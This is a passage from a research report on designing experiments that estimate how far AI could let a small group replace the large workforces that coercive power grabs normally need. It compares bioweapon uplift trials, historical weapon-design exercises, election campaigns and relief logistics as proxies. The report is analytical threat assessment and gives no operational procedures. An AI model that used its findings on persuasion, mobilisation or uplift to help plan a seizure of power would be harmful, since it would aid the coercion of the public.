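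The trial by Hong and colleagues reveals a weakness in the second recommendation. Almost nobody in the control group completed the core tasks, but almost nobody with AI did either, so the trial provided little evidence about its main question. A proxy should be too hard for most people without AI and feasible for a fair number of people with it. Researchers will rarely know that range in advance, so they need a pilot with both groups. Testing segments of the task separately also helps. In the laboratory trial, nobody could begin producing the virus before succeeding at growing cells, which limited the evidence about the later task.

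Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should stop testing for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where people get stuck and how they use AI. Such records can show how AI helps. In an earlier version of their study, they also showed that ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which a success rate would have missed. But a study of ten people can't establish the size of an effect, and anyone deciding whether five people could replace three hundred needs at least a rough estimate of it.

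AI companies also run small trials and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 found notable uplift when novices worked on acquiring biological weapons. The finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. Trials like these usually test planning and finding information, not laboratory work, so they can't show that a novice could carry out a plan. Earlier ones had as few as eight to ten participants, and in groups that small, one unusually able person can noticeably change the result. A company may still be right to act on weak evidence when the danger is serious.

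### Written tests against laboratory tests

Those who favour laboratory tests argue that describing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main barrier for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge. Hong and colleagues add that experts write most biology questions in technical language, and can recognize a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. Novices often can't, so a model's high score on such questions may overstate how much it would help them.

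One argument for written tests is that making biological weapons has historically required people with years of training, a barrier that Zhang and colleagues argue AI is lowering. Written tests are also cheaper and faster than laboratory trials, and can cover far more tasks. By the time an eight-week laboratory trial has been prepared, run, analysed and published, newer models have usually replaced the ones it tested. Models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people who learn to use AI better could gain more than those novices did.

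That last argument also applies to laboratory tests, and Hong and colleagues accept that their trial may underestimate what more proficient users could achieve. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice at asking questions may not be enough. Hong and colleagues had also expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. This weakens the case for laboratory tests, because it suggests that hands-on skill may be a lower barrier than many biologists assume, at least for some procedures.

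Laboratory trials are the better test of whether a novice can finish the work, which written tests tend to overestimate. Written tests are better for screening. If AI doesn't help people produce a correct plan, it is unlikely to help them carry one out, and a large uplift on a written test is a good reason to fund a laboratory trial. But a laboratory trial that finds no significant effect provides little reassurance if it had a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. Neither kind of test covers every step of the target activity. The laboratory participants, for instance, did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Both trials used models from 2025, so their figures should not be read as estimates for the models of late 2026.

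### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only published information. American officials wanted to know whether a few people could do work that had once taken a national programme. According to declassified reports that the National Security Archive (2025) has published and summarized, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966, and the other two finished the design. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but they had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing so that nobody could give away secrets through their reactions.

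They had a design after about three years and roughly three person-years of work. Livermore staff judged that it would have worked and produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

The physicists never built anything. They assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and a supply of nuclear material, and they identified the material as the main expense. The estimated running costs for producing it included the salaries of several hundred people. So the experiment showed that a very small team could replace the designers, but this did not make the rest of the programme any smaller.

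The design took three person-years. Suppose production took 300 people one year, or 300 person-years. By the recombination formula, eliminating the design work would reduce the operation's total labour by only 1 per cent, yet the production staff could not have made a weapon without a design. A labour-saving factor therefore misses cases in which AI supplies a small amount of essential work. Experimenters should ask which functions are essential to the operation and who could normally perform them, as well as how many hours they take.

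The choice of participants also limits the conclusion. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, James Frank, who edited the main report, suggested not. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they also knew that a bomb could be built, and they could draw on two decades of later publications. Part of the small team's apparent achievement was therefore the work of many other people.

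### Project Bacchus

Around 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small facility in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. *Nevada Test Site*, a page by the research organization GlobalSecurity, cites press reports that the project simulated a secret biological weapons programme run by a hostile state or a terrorist group. Accounts differ on when the project started.

The official statements are more limited. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) of 4 September, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the team used commercially available equipment and organisms to study "signatures", the signs by which an outsider might detect such activity. She said the team had produced only harmless substitutes and no biological agents. A government summary accompanying the department's *DoD News Briefing* (2001) gives another aim, to find out how easily someone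 could buy the necessary materials.

AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) adds details from Linda Ritchie, an army public affairs officer. The agency ran two tests, in November 1999 and August 2000, and the project cost about $1.6 million. The article opens with the claim that readers could start their own germ factory with a little scientific knowledge, but Ritchie said the work required some technical knowledge and would be difficult for someone like her, who had none.

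At most, the official statements about Bacchus establish that a government team could equip a small facility with ordinary commercial goods. The public record doesn't show that a handful of people can reproduce a state weapons programme, although people sometimes cite Bacchus as evidence of this. Ritchie would not say how many people worked at the facility or whether the tests produced any results, and most of the information was classified. The team also had the government's permission, so its members didn't have to fear arrest if a supplier reported them, and nobody attempted to use what they made.

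Still, the project was unusual for a proxy exercise because its organizers wanted to know what an outsider could detect, as well as whether the team could do the work. An uplift experiment could also measure detectability, since a small group with AI might leave more or fewer traces than a large group completing the same task.

### From individual skill to organizations

The participants in all three AI trials worked individually, and Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. Nobody had to divide up a job, settle a disagreement or wait for a colleague's approval, so the trials did not test whether AI can take over coordination. The Nth Country physicists worked together, but their team was so small that it had little to coordinate.

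The outcomes also don't measure labour. If 5 per cent of unaided novices answer a question correctly and 17 per cent do with AI, a group would need about twenty unaided novices, but only six with AI, to expect one correct answer. These are separate attempts at the same question, and most of them fail, so this doesn't mean that six people with AI can do the work of twenty. Adding people to an organization is supposed to get more of its work done. To calculate a labour-saving factor, researchers would have to record how many hours people needed to reach the same standard with and without AI, including the hours of those who failed. The six days saved in growing cells come closest to this, but participants were working on several tasks at once, so we don't know how many hours of work those days represent.

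Some of the design lessons do apply to organizations. Teams could write a plan for supplying a town or actually supply one in an exercise, and AI may well appear far more useful for the plan. Experimenters should measure deliveries rather than documents wherever they can, and give some teams both tasks to estimate the gap. They should also score each stage separately. In the laboratory, AI users were ahead at almost every step, but no more of them finished than participants without AI. An organization can likewise do most of its essential jobs faster and still fail because of one other.

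Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such measurements. The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and they overestimated how many people would finish without it. They were predicting the results of well-known procedures in a field with decades of records. Estimates of how much AI would help a coercive operation are based on much less evidence.

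## Election campaigns

An election campaign is the only one of the four proxies that reliably has both a fixed deadline and a rival who is trying to defeat it and can adapt.

### The work and its scale

A campaign manager and a few senior staff decide the strategy and the budget. Other staff write speeches and advertisements, deal with journalists, study the opponent, ask donors for money and keep records on voters. Field organizers recruit volunteers, who knock on doors, make phone calls and send texts.

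A group seeking power illegitimately would have to do at least five of the same things as an election campaign: persuade people, mobilize supporters at a particular time, raise money, keep everyone who speaks for it to the same message, and respond quickly to a rival.

The amount of work a campaign does is a better guide to its size than its headcount, because volunteers come and go and spending disclosures don't cover unpaid work. According to The Monkey Cage (2015), a political science blog, Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign made 35.8 million phone calls. If people dialled all of them at 20 an hour, the calls took about 1.8 million hours, or 100 hours each from 18,000 callers. The calling rate and the hours per caller are guesses, but even at 100 calls an hour, the campaign would have needed about 3,600 people working 100 hours each.

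Ace Parsi's 2026 campaign for a West Virginia seat in the House of Representatives was far smaller. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* mentions a campaign manager, some phone bankers and the candidate, who called many voters himself. To use either campaign as an experimental baseline, researchers would need its payroll and volunteer logs.

Neglecting this organization can hurt a campaign. The Texas Tribune (2026) attributed Jasmine Crockett's defeat in the Democratic Senate primary in Texas partly to her team's inability to grow in time. She was famous but had no campaign manager. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI Hitler videos and 'DOGE dividends'* makes a similar argument about two Republicans who relied on online reach and lost. But both faced opponents endorsed by Donald Trump, so they would probably have lost anyway.

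### How campaigns have used AI

Many campaigns now use AI. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that 83 per cent of strategists and consultants in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants said they used it regularly. In an earlier survey by the same association, 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones used AI daily, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a Washington Post finding that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, even though leading AI companies limit such uses. None of these figures measures how many hours AI saved.

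Saikat Chakrabarti's unsuccessful run for the House in California is one of the clearest cases of replacement. According to Hindustan Times, three of his staff used AI to write substitutes for nearly all the software the campaign would otherwise have paid for, from voter-outreach apps to website-design tools. This saved the campaign money by replacing the work of outside suppliers, but it did not necessarily reduce the number of staff the campaign needed.

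AI has also taken over some of the texting that volunteers used to do. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that in almost all cases a person still writes and sends the first message, and the AI answers if the voter replies. The campaign supplies the material the system may draw on. One vendor, Convos, also has its system rate each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again.

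Most voters do not reply to the texts. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7 per cent of the number sent. Vector Political, a firm that runs such systems for Democrats, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. Both sets of figures come from people with a reason to make the technology look good.

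A chatbot that keeps to approved material should help a campaign stay on message, since it has less room to improvise than a volunteer. But Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides texting and fundraising tools to progressive groups, warned Javaid that chatbots can give false information and that voters can provoke them into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice.

Automated conversations can also create work. Parsi planned to have phone bankers follow them up, and he personally called voters whom the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. Volunteers for Swing Left, a progressive group, still knock on doors and record voice memos afterwards, and AI analyses hundreds of these memos at a time. The analysis may improve the campaign's message, but it doesn't reduce the time volunteers spend canvassing.

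The best-known campaigns built largely around AI took place in 2024. Victor Miller promised to let a chatbot make the decisions if he became mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He won 327 of 11,036 votes, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*. Anno Takahiro, running for governor of Tokyo, had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth of 56 candidates, and voters later elected him to the upper house of Japan's parliament. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, concluded that no candidate had yet used AI to revolutionize campaigning. Campaigns used AI more in 2026, but no candidate appears to have replaced most of their campaign staff with it.

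### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persuasion. It describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

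Randomly recruited members of the public competed for £10 bonuses, while the other human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
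| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

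The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away part of a small bonus is a much easier decision than making a large donation or joining a risky cause.

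Most of the persuasion faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations in the first three experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

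The canvassers might have done better in person, since most of their experience was not in typed conversations. The participants had also agreed to talk and were paid for it, whereas about 98 per cent of the people Parsi's campaign texted did not have a conversation. Persuaders and participants were strangers, so the results may not apply to someone trying to win over a colleague or an old friend. An operation that depends on a few officials would need persuasion between people who know each other more than persuasion that works on thousands of voters.

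The experiments also didn't measure labour. An effect nearly twice as large as a canvasser's doesn't mean a labour-saving factor of two, because a campaign can hold many AI conversations at once without anyone typing. Suppose volunteers would have needed 14 minutes for each of Parsi's 400 conversations, or 93 hours in all. If preparing and checking the AI system took 20 hours, the labour-saving factor for this function would be 4.7. Every follow-up call would lower it. The campaign could have saved at most 93 hours, about nine weeks of work for one volunteer at ten hours a week.

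### From persuasion to votes

Campaign contact seldom changes votes in American general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter persuaded in 800. The nine new experiments, which tested door-to-door canvassing, had an average effect of zero.

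Kalla and Broockman explain this by party loyalty and competing messages. Near election day, voters have already heard the arguments that interest them, and most can decide by party label alone. Contact earlier in the year can appear to work, but the effect fades before the election. They found larger effects in ballot measures (3.2 points) and primaries (4.5 points), where voters have no party label to guide them, although the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

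There are exceptions in general elections too. Kalla and Broockman (2017) summarize early experiments that Working America, a canvassing organization, ran to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition. If AI made such experiments cheap, it might help a campaign more by identifying persuadable voters than by talking to them.

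The experiments in the meta-analysis tested human canvassers, mail, phone calls and advertisements, so they don't rule out a larger effect from AI. But the evidence suggests that it is harder to persuade people about candidates than about policies. In a *Nature* experiment described by CBS News, chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. Those shifts are well below the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for policies.

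Campaigns have a clearer effect on whether people vote at all. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Enos and Fowler (2015) compared people in the same television market but different states. Voters on the Colorado and Wyoming sides of the Denver market, for example, saw the same advertisements, but the 2012 presidential campaigns contacted only the Coloradans intensively. Enos and Fowler estimate that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out 2.6 million people who would not otherwise have voted.

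A single contact raises turnout much less than a whole campaign does. Enos and Fowler cite average gains of 1.0 percentage point from a canvasser's visit, 0.7 from a piece of mail and 0.4 from a phone call. But in Nevada, the Romney campaign attempted about 5 calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and 0.5 visits for every eligible voter. Multiplying these by the average gains gives 3 points, or 6 if the Obama campaign did as much. That rough figure is not far below the estimate for a whole campaign, which fits Enos and Fowler's finding of little sign of diminishing returns. So if AI let five people make as many effective contacts as a large field operation, the effect on turnout could be substantial.

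### Why votes are a poor outcome measure

These findings make the election result a bad measure of what a team accomplished. Five people with AI could do the work of fifty and still lose, because most persuasion near an election has no effect or because the opponent mobilized as many supporters. They could also win because the economy improved or the opponent had a scandal.

The sample size makes the problem worse. Suppose vote shares vary by 5 points (one standard deviation, written σ) for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and AI adds 1 point (written δ). With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the number of races in each group is

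$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 25}{1} = 392$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Two groups would need 784 races in total, but the House of Representatives has only 435 seats. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent chance of detection, which would require about 650 races per group. Adding unaided teams of several sizes would increase the total further.

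If researchers used polls and earlier results to improve their predictions and cut the unexplained variation to 2.5 points, 98 races per group would be enough. Recording only who won would increase the number needed, because a narrow defeat would count the same as a heavy one. In evenly matched races, one extra point raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 58 per cent, and detecting that increase takes roughly 600 races per group.

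### Measures short of victory

Experimenters would do better to measure each function separately, together with the hours it took.

| Function | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Change in opinion several weeks after contact, compared with people whom the team did not contact | Opinions may change back once the rival responds |
| Mobilization | Official turnout records for people randomly chosen for contact | Turnout says little about willingness to do anything costlier than vote |
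| Fundraising | Money raised per hour of work, after costs | It depends heavily on how well known the candidate is |
| Message discipline | Contradictions and errors that judges find in a sample of statements | A team that says very little will do well |
| Rapid response | Time until the team has an accurate reply to an attack | A fast reply may draw attention to the attack |
| Coordination | Share of planned events and volunteer shifts that take place | A team can improve its score by planning less |

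Randomizing voters within a race avoids part of the sample-size problem. Detecting a rise in turnout from 50 to 51 per cent takes about 39,000 voters per group, which is realistic for a texting campaign. But this design tests the messages, so it can't show how a team's size or access to AI affects its work.

All these measures share a further weakness, because none establishes that doing a function well leads to power.

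### What a campaign leaves out

On the earlier checklist, a campaign is a good proxy for opposition and the need for coordination but a poor one for secrecy and the willingness of participants. Campaign supporters volunteer because they agree with the candidate, while a coercive operation may have to spend many more hours supervising reluctant people. A labour-saving factor measured in a campaign would not reflect those extra hours.

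The law also protects campaigning, so a campaign can hire staff openly, buy software, store its records with ordinary companies and ask the police for help if someone threatens its volunteers. A clandestine group would lose many of these advantages, so results from a campaign would probably overestimate how much AI would help such a group. A campaign also faces a less dangerous opponent than a group trying to seize power would, because a rival candidate can buy advertisements but can't arrest the campaign's organizers.

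Campaigns seek publicity for their candidate, but less for their tools. Vendors told Javaid that clients prefer not to advertise their use of AI texting, partly to keep a competitive advantage and because nobody knows how the public will react. But these clients are protecting a trade secret, and discovery would at most embarrass them. California and North Dakota restrict even this concealment by requiring campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant.

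A campaign can't compel anyone. Voters can ignore its texts, close the door or vote for the other side, so much of its work is persuasion. An operation based on force might spend more of its time guarding places or watching people.

Results on fundraising and message production are the most likely to carry over to coercive and clandestine operations, because the work is similar. Results on mass persuasion are less certain to carry over, because the audience and the stakes differ. Results on coordination deserve the least weight, because they come from people who want to cooperate and can talk freely.

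### Live races, mock elections and past races

Testing AI in real campaigns could change who wins. If researchers gave AI to campaigns in 392 evenly matched races and it added one point in each, about 31 candidates would win who would otherwise have lost. A more effective AI would change more results. Dividing the help equally between the parties would protect the national balance, but the study would still change who represents those 31 districts.

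Researchers can partly avoid this by studying outreach that a campaign has already decided to do. For example, Working America paid for and ran the nine experiments that Kalla and Broockman added, and both advised it without pay. This is harder with an uplift experiment, which must give some teams a tool and withhold it from others. Funding may also be a problem, since Longview Philanthropy's call excluded work aimed at influencing elections.

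A mock election avoids the problem. Researchers could recruit people as voters, invent the candidates, and have teams of different sizes campaign against each other for a few days, with or without AI. Each team would face a real opponent that could adapt. But voters would have no party loyalty to invented candidates, so a mock election would resemble a primary and probably overstate how much campaigning persuades voters in a general election. Giving the candidates real party labels would reduce this bias.

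Mock elections also need many voters. In an evenly divided electorate of 100, chance differences in who takes part produce a standard deviation of 5 points, so detecting a one-point effect would again take 392 elections per group. At £12 an hour, about what Hackenburg and colleagues paid, one hour from each of the 78,400 voters would cost roughly £940,000, excluding the teams' pay. Detecting a five-point effect would take only 16 elections per group. Asking voters for their opinions before and after the campaign would reduce the cost further.

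AI-simulated voters would be much cheaper than real ones. Axios describes Aaru, a platform that imitates groups of voters with AI agents that campaigns can poll. An experiment on such agents would mostly show whether one AI system can persuade another. Researchers could use the agents to rehearse a study, but they would have to check the results against real people before drawing conclusions about persuasion.

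Researchers could use past races by giving teams the information a campaign had on a particular day and asking them to plan its next week or answer an attack. Judges would compare the teams' work with what the campaign did. This is cheap, can't affect an election, and lets researchers use the campaign's own staffing records as a baseline. However, the opponent can't react to what the teams do, and an AI model may have learned the outcome in training, so the races would have to be more recent than the model's training data.

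Comparing campaigns that chose to use AI with those that didn't would be less reliable. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) cites a New York Times report that campaigns short of money had adopted AI tools rapidly. Such campaigns may lose more often for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

Mock elections are better for measuring coordination and response to a rival, because the opponent can adapt and researchers can vary the size of the teams. Past races are better for finding out how many people a campaign needs and how those people spend their time. Researchers could use them to decide which jobs a mock campaign should include and how much time each should take.

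## Disaster-relief logistics

A relief operation has to get food, water and tents to people in many places within days, often over damaged roads, whereas an election campaign can do much of its work by phone and text. Disaster relief involves more physical work than the other three proxies, so it is the best of the four for finding out where AI stops saving labour.

### One operation, step by step

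Suppose an earthquake damages the towns in a mountain district, and a relief agency opens eight distribution sites there. The agency's staff first use phone calls, photographs and satellite images to estimate which towns need help most. They order supplies, decide how much each site should get and look for roads that are still open. Other workers load, drive and unload the trucks and hand out parcels. The plan turns out to have errors, such as a route over a collapsed bridge, a site with twice as many blankets as it needs, and a village missing from the list. Someone has to notice each error and usually someone has to drive out to correct it.

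The person-hours in this table are invented, but they show how the work might divide.

| Step | Information work (hours) | Work on the spot (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing need | Mapping damage, sorting messages (200) | Visiting the towns (200) |
| Buying | Comparing offers, placing orders (150) | Receiving and checking goods (50) |
| Allocating | Matching stock to needs (100) | Counting stock (50) |
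| Routing and delivery | Choosing roads, scheduling trucks (100) | Loading, driving, unloading (1,150) |
| Staffing sites | Rotas and lists of recipients (250) | Handing out parcels, managing queues (2,450) |
| Correcting errors | Comparing complaints with records (200) | Extra trips and recounts (100) |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 |

If AI let staff do the information work ten times as fast, the operation would take 4,100 hours instead of 5,000, a labour-saving factor of 1.2. If the information work took no time, the factor would be 1.25, and a job for thirty people would still need twenty-four. Five people couldn't run the operation however fast they worked, because eight sites open at the same hour and each needs staff.

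A better delivery plan would also shorten the physical work. Cutting loading and driving time by a fifth would save 230 hours, more than twice the time staff spend making the plan.

### Tests of AI in relief work

The clearest savings so far are in assessing damage. The World Food Programme reports that SKAI, a tool it developed with Google Research, delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77 per cent lower cost, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). Speed is a poor measure of labour saved, since the 77 per cent saving reduces cost by a factor of only about 4.3. Some of the cost is presumably for images and computing, so neither figure is a labour-saving factor.

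Damage assessment also still requires people. After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and its local partner used HASTE, a damage-mapping tool that needs a human operator to label example images, train a model for each disaster and review the model's estimates. Overhead images can't show whether someone is alive under the rubble, as Ya Libnan points out.

AI can also help with written reports. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 language models sort statements from 150 synthetic humanitarian interviews into preset categories. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) claims that such models can write accurate situation reports by themselves, although running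 costs limit their use in real time.

Deciding which message is most urgent may be harder. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) describes a message that human raters judged highly urgent in every language, while AI models' ratings ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". This is a single example from a study with few human raters, but if the pattern is common, an agency that used AI models to sort messages by urgency could send less help to speakers of some languages. The error would be hard to notice because each rating looks reasonable by itself.

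Results for buying, allocating and routing are harder to find. Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (2026) describes a project in which researchers are using reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to plan logistics when infrastructure is badly damaged. The Indian Express' *From Nepal to India, how AI is improving disaster management* describes a case of record checking in Nepal, where an engineer in the finance ministry built a web portal that matched crowdsourced reports of missing people with official lists of the dead and injured. The portal came into widespread use. One person evidently met a need that many people had, but nobody has measured how many clerks it would have taken to do the matching without the portal.

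Delivery has changed much less. According to Dawn's *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid*, the World Food Programme plans to test a remotely steered version of the Sherp, an amphibious truck, in Uganda in 2028. The aim is to protect drivers, several of whom have died. A person in a control room would still steer the truck on the dangerous last stretch, so the change would save lives but not much working time. Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project at the German Aerospace Center, says full autonomy is possible but that no algorithm could safely handle a crowd of desperate people surrounding a truck.

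None of these tests compared a small team with AI to larger teams without it. Together they suggest large savings on a few information tasks and almost none on physical work.

### Firefighting microworlds

Researchers have used simulated fires to study command since at least the early 1990s. They call such a simulation a microworld, a small, controlled environment that keeps a few important features of the real one. In C3Fire, a widely used example, a team directs fire engines against a forest fire that spreads across a map, faster in strong wind. The engines can run out of water and fuel, and tankers have to resupply them, so the game includes a small logistics problem.

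Granlund, Granlund and Dahlbäck (2011), in *The Impact of GPS Support on the Performance of Municipal Crisis Management*, used a firefighting simulation to test whether a live map helps a team. Each team had six people. Three worked in a command post and could act only by sending messages to the other three, who each controlled three fire engines. Some command posts had a screen showing the position and view of every engine, and the others had a paper map. Every team fought five fires of 20 minutes each and watched a replay after each one. The researchers tested 22 teams of students and 18 teams of professionals from Swedish municipalities.

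The student teams with the live map lost significantly less land to the fire than those with paper maps. The professionals did about equally well with either map. Among professionals with the live map, command posts with only rescue-service staff did much better in the last fire than posts that also included other municipal staff. There was no such difference among professionals with paper maps.

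The comparison between the two kinds of command post is fragile because it involves only eight teams, after Granlund and colleagues dropped an outlier, and they didn't assign people to the posts at random. The score may also have been unfair to professionals, who protected houses, kept some engines in reserve and sometimes let scrub burn, whereas students sent everything to the first fire they saw. Since the score counted all burnt land equally, it would not have shown whether the live map helped professionals save more houses.

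Still, the messages suggest how a useful tool can fail to help. With the live map, the mixed command posts sent many more precise orders, such as telling an engine to go to an exact position, than general ones, such as fighting the fire west of the town. Seeing every engine may have tempted them to direct each one. A five-person team with AI could have the same problem, because its members would have to do jobs they weren't trained for. *GPS Impact on Performance, Response Time and Communication* (Granlund and Granlund, 2011) reviewed three studies of this kind with 304 participants and likewise found that people's backgrounds affected the results. An experiment that recruits only students could therefore give misleading results for professionals.

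In *Role Allocation and Team Structure in Command and Control Teams*, Jobidon, Turcotte and colleagues gave the members of 24 four-person teams fixed jobs, such as search and rescue or supplying fuel and water, and let another 24 teams organize themselves. The self-organizing teams invented some new combinations of jobs but then kept them. Across four ten-minute firefighting scenarios, their members changed roles in only 12 of 288 possible cases, even when the fire spread faster or a second one started. In a short uplift experiment, a team with AI might likewise keep the first division of work it tries, even a poor one, and the measured uplift would then be too low.

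People's beliefs about a teammate can also affect how they work together. In *Automated Intelligent Agents*, Colebank (2008) had 12 three-person teams play C3Fire with a fourth member who was secretly working for the researchers. This person sat in the same room in one session, and in the other the team was told that the fourth member was an automated agent in a different location. The teams performed equally well in both sessions, but they trusted the supposed agent less, gave more orders and shared less information. Distance may explain some of this, since only the supposed agent was out of sight. Attitudes to AI have probably also changed since 2008.

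### Transfer to military staffs

The fire simulation C3Fire has military roots. Granlund built it to allow more controlled experiments after studying a system for training the staffs of infantry battalions (*C³Fire*, 1997). *Monitoring experiences from command and control research with the C3Fire microworld* (Granlund, 2003) describes three studies whose 192 participants included 60 professional officers. According to *C3Fire in command and control research* (Johansson, Persson and colleagues, 2003), even this fairly simple simulation reflects some crucial aspects of teamwork.

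Military researchers find the game useful, but this does not establish that its results predict how a military staff will perform. A direct test would have the same teams fight a simulated fire and complete a staff exercise, then check whether the teams that gained most from a tool in one also gained most in the other. None of these studies appears to have run such a test.

In the nearest evidence, *Nett Warrior C3Conflict Experiment*, Smith (2011) used a related war game. Three soldiers led a simulated squad, and either all three or only the most senior one had a live map showing everyone's position. Smith made 18 predictions that the squad would do better when all three had the map. The results confirmed ten, and the squad did not do better on any measure when only the senior soldier had it. Shared maps therefore helped soldiers in a military game and students in a firefighting game, but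 not professional crisis teams as a whole. A team's training and habits may matter more than whether its task is civilian or military, though the two games differed, as did the comparisons within them.

### AI in military staff planning

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools on simulated military problems in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies supply software that proposes plans, and the organizers compare them with plans proposed by military personnel.

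In DASH 2, the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Their accuracy was about the same as people's. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take an officer 50 hours, so people would need another tool to narrow them down. Some of the options also wouldn't work, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

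*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, held in September 2025, AI systems produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones.

This comparison was harder on the human planners than the results suggest. The organizers gave them problems outside their normal training, and one participant had only two years' training, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material under deliberate time pressure. The 97 per cent figure is the result for the best of several tools, and its developers had cleaned the data and reworked the written briefing so that the software could use it. If that preparation took 40 hours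 (an invented figure), a tool that saved 18 minutes per plan would need more than 130 plans to make up the time.

Generating options is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If all the steps took equally long, eliminating this one would save less than 8 per cent of the time. The programme's director told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that they were not a standalone replacement for human planners.

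In both relief work and military planning, AI can make a particular information task more than ten times faster, but people still have to prepare its inputs or check its results. We can't say whether AI affects the quality of the work similarly in the two fields, because the relief studies measured damage maps and sorted interviews, the DASH experiments measured whole plans, and nobody seems to have tested one AI system on matched relief and military tasks.

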